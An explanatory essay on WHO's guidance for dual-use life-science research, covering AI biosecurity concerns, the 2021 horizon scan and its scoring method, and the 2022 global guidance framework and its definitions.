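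WHO's main security concern about AI is that models that help scientists find useful compounds could also help someone develop toxic ones. It adds that AI could make it easier to synthesise dangerous viruses or create more transmissible strains. Its other concerns are that language models invent answers and references, that AI systems reproduce biases in their training data, that designers may leave out ethical standards, and that regulation may not keep up. Invented references might lead honest researchers into mistakes, but the security risk could come from correct answers given to someone who means harm.

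WHO concludes that AI models need to be built in ways that do not increase the risks, but the passage gives no method for doing so. WHO addresses the guidance mainly to institutions, regulators, funders and publishers, who often have little control over how a company builds its models but can control how their own researchers use them. For example, an institute could apply the question about misuse to an AI project before it starts and again before anyone shares the results.

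World Health Assembly resolution WHA77.7, of 31 May 2024, deals more directly with the lack of national rules. Besides national plans, it calls on member states to train staff and promote a risk-based approach and a culture of biosafety and biosecurity. It also asks WHO's secretariat to give technical help, monitor developments and convene discussions on standards. If countries act on it, more laboratories will have national guidelines to follow when they reach section 8.9 of the manual. But the resolution covers exposure to and release of biological and other materials, so a government could carry it out without deciding how to handle dangerous data or designs. WHO's *Strengthening national laboratory biosafety and biosecurity policies and frameworks* (2025), a draft resolution for the Eastern Mediterranean region, cites WHA77.7 and concerns the policies of countries in that region.

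## The 2021 horizon scan: looking for risks before they arrive

The 2010 guidance and the 2020 manual help people judge work that a laboratory has already planned or begun. For the 2021 scan, WHO asked experts from several disciplines which scientific and technological developments could cause concern over the next two decades. The experts settled on 15 priorities. Pandora Report (2021), a biodefence newsletter, announced the results on 29 October 2021.

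### Why WHO looked ahead

WHO's programme of work for 2019 to 2023 committed it to monitoring new scientific fields closely and giving guidance on the challenges they pose. According to WHO, its Science Division set up a foresight function in 2020 to help member states build horizon scanning into their health planning. Governments have reason to want this help because laws can take years to draft and pass. A ministry that waits for a technique to cause trouble may not regulate it until long after laboratories have adopted it.

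In the same year, WHO held three discussions on DURC with funders, journals and scientific academies. WHO lists participants from the US National Institutes of Health, the Gates Foundation, *Science* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and from academies in countries including Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. The preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv also had a representative. These servers post papers before peer review, so a dangerous detail may already be public by the time a journal editor notices it.

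The scan's introduction, posted by the Cambridge research centre CSER, describes a substantial increase in dual-use research of concern over the previous two decades. Its examples include the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, which extended the approach of the 2002 poliovirus experiment to a much larger virus. The introduction also warns that dual-use problems arise in many disciplines, beyond gain-of-function experiments. A panel of only virologists would probably have missed some of them.

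Luke Kemp prepared the report with Kai Ilchmann, Soatiana Rajatonirina and Anna Laura Ross. The last three also contributed to WHO's 2022 framework, and Ross directed its preparation.

### How the experts scored the issues

The scan used a procedure called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. An IDEA exercise usually runs as follows:

1. Investigate. Each expert studies the issues alone and gives a first score in private.
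2. Discuss. The experts see the range of scores and exchange evidence and reasons.
3. Estimate. Each expert gives a second private score, which may be the same as the first.
4. Aggregate. The organisers combine the second scores mathematically.

The order matters because people in a meeting tend to defer to whoever is most senior or speaks first. Suppose a famous virologist dismisses a worry about laboratory software. A younger computer scientist who knows the software better might keep quiet, and the organisers would record a consensus that did not exist. Under IDEA, the computer scientist has already given the issue a high score. The group can see that someone disagrees and ask for the reasons, and afterwards everyone can change their score without backing down in public.

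Private scoring does not correct errors that the whole panel shares. If nobody on the panel knows about a development, nobody will propose it, and a second round of scoring will not reveal the omission. The choice of experts therefore affects the results at least as much as the scoring method does.

In the 2021 scan, experts scored each issue from 1 to 100 on its impact and plausibility combined. A single score makes very different issues easy to rank, but it doesn't show why an issue ranks where it does. A likely development that would harm few people can get the same score as an unlikely one that would kill millions. A health ministry might handle the first with routine rules, while the second might justify stockpiling vaccines or restricting a few experiments.

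Averages can also hide disagreement. If ten experts all give an issue 50, its average is 50. If five give it 10 and five give it 90, the average is still 50, but half the panel thinks the issue is urgent and half thinks it hardly matters. Anyone who uses such a ranking needs to see the spread of scores as well as the order.

Disagreement among the experts was a difficulty in the scan. Individual scores for one priority, the lack of a global framework for dual-use research of concern (DURC), ran from about 1 to about 99. At least one expert thought the issue was close to the most important on the list, and at least one thought it was close to the least important. One or two unusual votes can produce a range that wide, so it does not prove that the panel was evenly split.

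Part of the spread in scores may come from asking experts to rate the "plausibility" of something that was already a fact in 2021, the lack of a global framework. The term makes more sense for a technology that may or may not arrive. One expert could have given a high score because the lack was certain, while another gave a low score because they thought a framework would change little. The discussion stage should clear up such misunderstandings, though it cannot settle a disagreement about whether international guidance works.

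Expert scores are also hard to check afterwards. *As concerns grow over bioweapons, there is a need for more scrutiny*, in Research Professional News, quotes the scan's warning that, over the next five years, the surge of money for research on the COVID-19 virus might lead to better countermeasures but also to the discovery of more virulent strains. The warning is reasonable, since the same experiments can lead to both. But the five years ended in 2026, and it is hard to say whether the experts were right, because they said only that these things might happen. They could have made the forecast checkable by giving the probability of a specific result by a specific date, such as a published report of a more virulent laboratory strain by the end of 2026.

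A ministry can use a horizon scan to learn which subjects informed people think deserve a closer look, and the discussion can bring together facts that no single expert had. The scores are judgements about priority, so a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of harm.

WHO ran another scan at about the same time, and the two are easy to confuse because both produced 15 topics. WHO's *Emerging trends and technologies* (2022) presents new technologies and scientific advances relevant to global public health. The 2021 scan covered developments that could cause concern, and some of its priorities were weaknesses in governance.

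### Two priorities about governance

One of these priorities was safety by design in dual-use research projects. This means identifying a project's possible benefits and risks early, while the researchers can still change the plan. For example, a team that wants to know how a virus enters human cells might be able to use a version that cannot reproduce. It could also agree in advance to stop and call for a review if an altered virus proves more harmful than expected. Such a rule would have suited the mousepox experiment because it does not require anyone to foresee the result.

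Safety by design is much weaker when the knowledge itself is dangerous. If a project aims to find out which mutations help a virus spread, using a safer strain lowers the risk of an accident, but a successful experiment still produces the list of mutations. The team can make the project safe only by changing the question, and may reasonably object that answering that question is the purpose of the work. Somebody has to decide whether the answer is worth having, and safety by design does not establish who that should be.

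The other governance priority was the lack of a global framework. WHO's earlier consultations had identified this as a critical gap, and the scan described existing regulations, norms and laws as fragmented among countries and stakeholders. The case for a shared framework is strongest for research that crosses borders. A project's funder, laboratory and publisher may be in three different countries, and each may assume that another has checked for misuse.

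However, the scan is weak evidence that independent experts discovered this need, because WHO's consultations had already identified the gap and WHO was developing a framework before the scan came out. It held a first consultation meeting on 11 March 2021, and expert working groups met from May to September. The sceptics on the panel may also have had a point, since a framework that countries can ignore does not by itself end fragmentation.

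### From research excellence to oversight

WHO published the *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* in 2022, after an online consultation in February and March. Emmanuelle Tuerlings, who had led the project behind the 2010 guidance, also prepared this document, but she and the working groups structured it differently.

| | 2010 guidance | 2022 framework |
|---|---|---|
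| First pillar | Research excellence | Biosafety |
| Second pillar | Ethics | Laboratory biosecurity |
| Third pillar | Biosafety and laboratory biosecurity | Oversight of dual-use research |

The 2022 framework no longer treats research excellence and ethics as pillars, though it has a section on the values and principles that should guide decisions. This is an improvement for people who run laboratories. An institute can appoint someone to oversee dual-use research and check whether that person has reviewed a project, whereas "research excellence" is hard to assign to anyone. But the 2010 pillars offered more to countries whose main problem was too little research, because the earlier guidance treated stronger research systems as part of the safeguard.

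WHO's *Towards a global guidance framework for the responsible use of life sciences* (2022), a summary of the working groups' conclusions from May that year, contains invented cases that show why oversight needed separate attention. In one, a new graduate student in microbiology knows how to protect herself and her samples and has heard not to open the laboratory door to strangers. She designs her own experiments between weekly meetings with her supervisor, but she has never heard of DURC or thought about what her results might make possible. Her university has covered biosafety and introduced biosecurity, but nobody has taught her to consider misuse.

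In another case, a scientist refuses to ship influenza samples abroad because of the risks and invites a foreign colleague's postdoctoral researcher to work in her laboratory. The visitor develops a new method for genetically altering the virus and submits a paper. The journal's managing editor cannot tell whether the paper contains information that someone could misuse. Although the host was careful about the samples, no one worries that the research itself could be misused until the editor sees the finished work.

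The framework itself distinguishes four ways in which research can lead to harm:

- An accident, such as an infection in a laboratory or an incident while someone is collecting or transporting samples.
- An unanticipated finding, such as the more virulent mousepox virus.
- An application with consequences that nobody intended, such as the approved release of an organism with a gene drive that later damages the environment.
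- Deliberate misuse, such as the anthrax letters of 2001.

Distinguishing surprising results from accidents fixes a problem in the 2010 guidance, where WHO classed the mousepox result as an "accident". A laboratory manager can now see that preventing spills and dealing with surprising results are different jobs.

The three pillars do not cover all four routes equally well. A regulator could approve the release of a gene-drive mosquito that then harms an ecosystem. Biosafety covers inadvertent release and biosecurity covers unauthorised release, but this release would be deliberate and approved, and nobody would have misused anything. WHO did consider the problem, including a gene drive among the framework's seven practice scenarios, but a country that set up only one office for each pillar could still have no office responsible for this risk.

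### Clearer definitions

The framework also separates two terms that the 2021 scan had blurred. It keeps dual-use research as the broad class and limits DURC to work that someone could "easily" misapply to do harm, with little or no modification. In the May summary, WHO had attached the condition about modification to "dual-use" in general, which would have made the broad term nearly as narrow as DURC. With the condition moved to DURC, a committee can start by asking how much more work a person would need to do to cause harm with the results.

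The new definition of DURC has no minimum level of harm, although the 2020 manual had required a significant threat. Read literally, the new definition includes a study that someone could easily use to make a few plants sick. Most committees would probably exclude such a study, but they would be relying on their own judgement.

WHO also narrowed its definition of "biorisk". The May definition still included naturally occurring disease, but the final one covers only harm from accidents or from inadvertent or deliberate misuse of the life sciences. This suits a document about research, because a research institute cannot prevent a new virus from passing from animals to people.

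### AI and other converging fields

In the framework, WHO lists AI, chemistry and nanotechnology as fields increasingly converging with the life sciences, and gives this convergence as one reason governance lags behind research. The May summary explains that risks can emerge where two fields meet, and that traditional biological risk frameworks do not always cover them.

A project to design proteins with software, like the earlier example of vaccine-escape predictions, could go unreviewed if the biosafety committee leaves it to a computer science department that has no procedure for biological risks, even if both follow their own rules. WHO therefore wanted its section on governance tools to reach people in AI and computer science as well as biologists, and it wrote one of its seven checklists for the private sector. This is more useful than guidance for public laboratories alone, because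 a company may develop such software without belonging to a university or applying for a public grant. But the framework is voluntary, and a software company that does not consider itself part of the life sciences has little reason to read it.

One scenario concerns mutational scanning, in which researchers make many versions of a gene and measure the effect of each change. The method can help vaccine designers anticipate how a virus will evolve, but it produces data that anyone can copy. Committees can use the scenario to practice reviewing a project whose main danger may come from its data.

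### The advisory group and later work

WHO then set up a technical advisory group on dual-use research and responsible life science, known as TAG-RULS DUR, to give it independent advice. The group has 20 members and first met on 24 January 2024. It held a three-day meeting in Geneva that April and met again that June and October and in January 2025. Unlike a horizon scan, which records what its panel thought at one time, a standing group can return to a subject when the evidence changes. Uganda has meanwhile piloted the framework, which lets WHO test its advice across a whole country, whereas the 2010 questionnaire was first piloted at a single institute.

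WHO has more recently concentrated on helping people use the framework. The InterAcademy Partnership's *New WHO Online Course on Dual-Use Research and the Responsible Use* announced a course on the WHO Academy platform that teaches people, in several languages, to identify, assess and reduce the risks of misuse. In February 2026 WHO also issued questions and answers on how different groups can apply the framework.

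According to WHO, participants at the September 2025 meeting with publishers and editors compared the methods that journals now use, including asking authors to declare possible dual-use concerns, sending papers to expert reviewers and referring difficult cases to more senior staff. They also named AI as a challenge. Author declarations take little effort, but they work only if authors recognise the danger in their own research, and the graduate student in WHO's invented case would have had nothing to declare.
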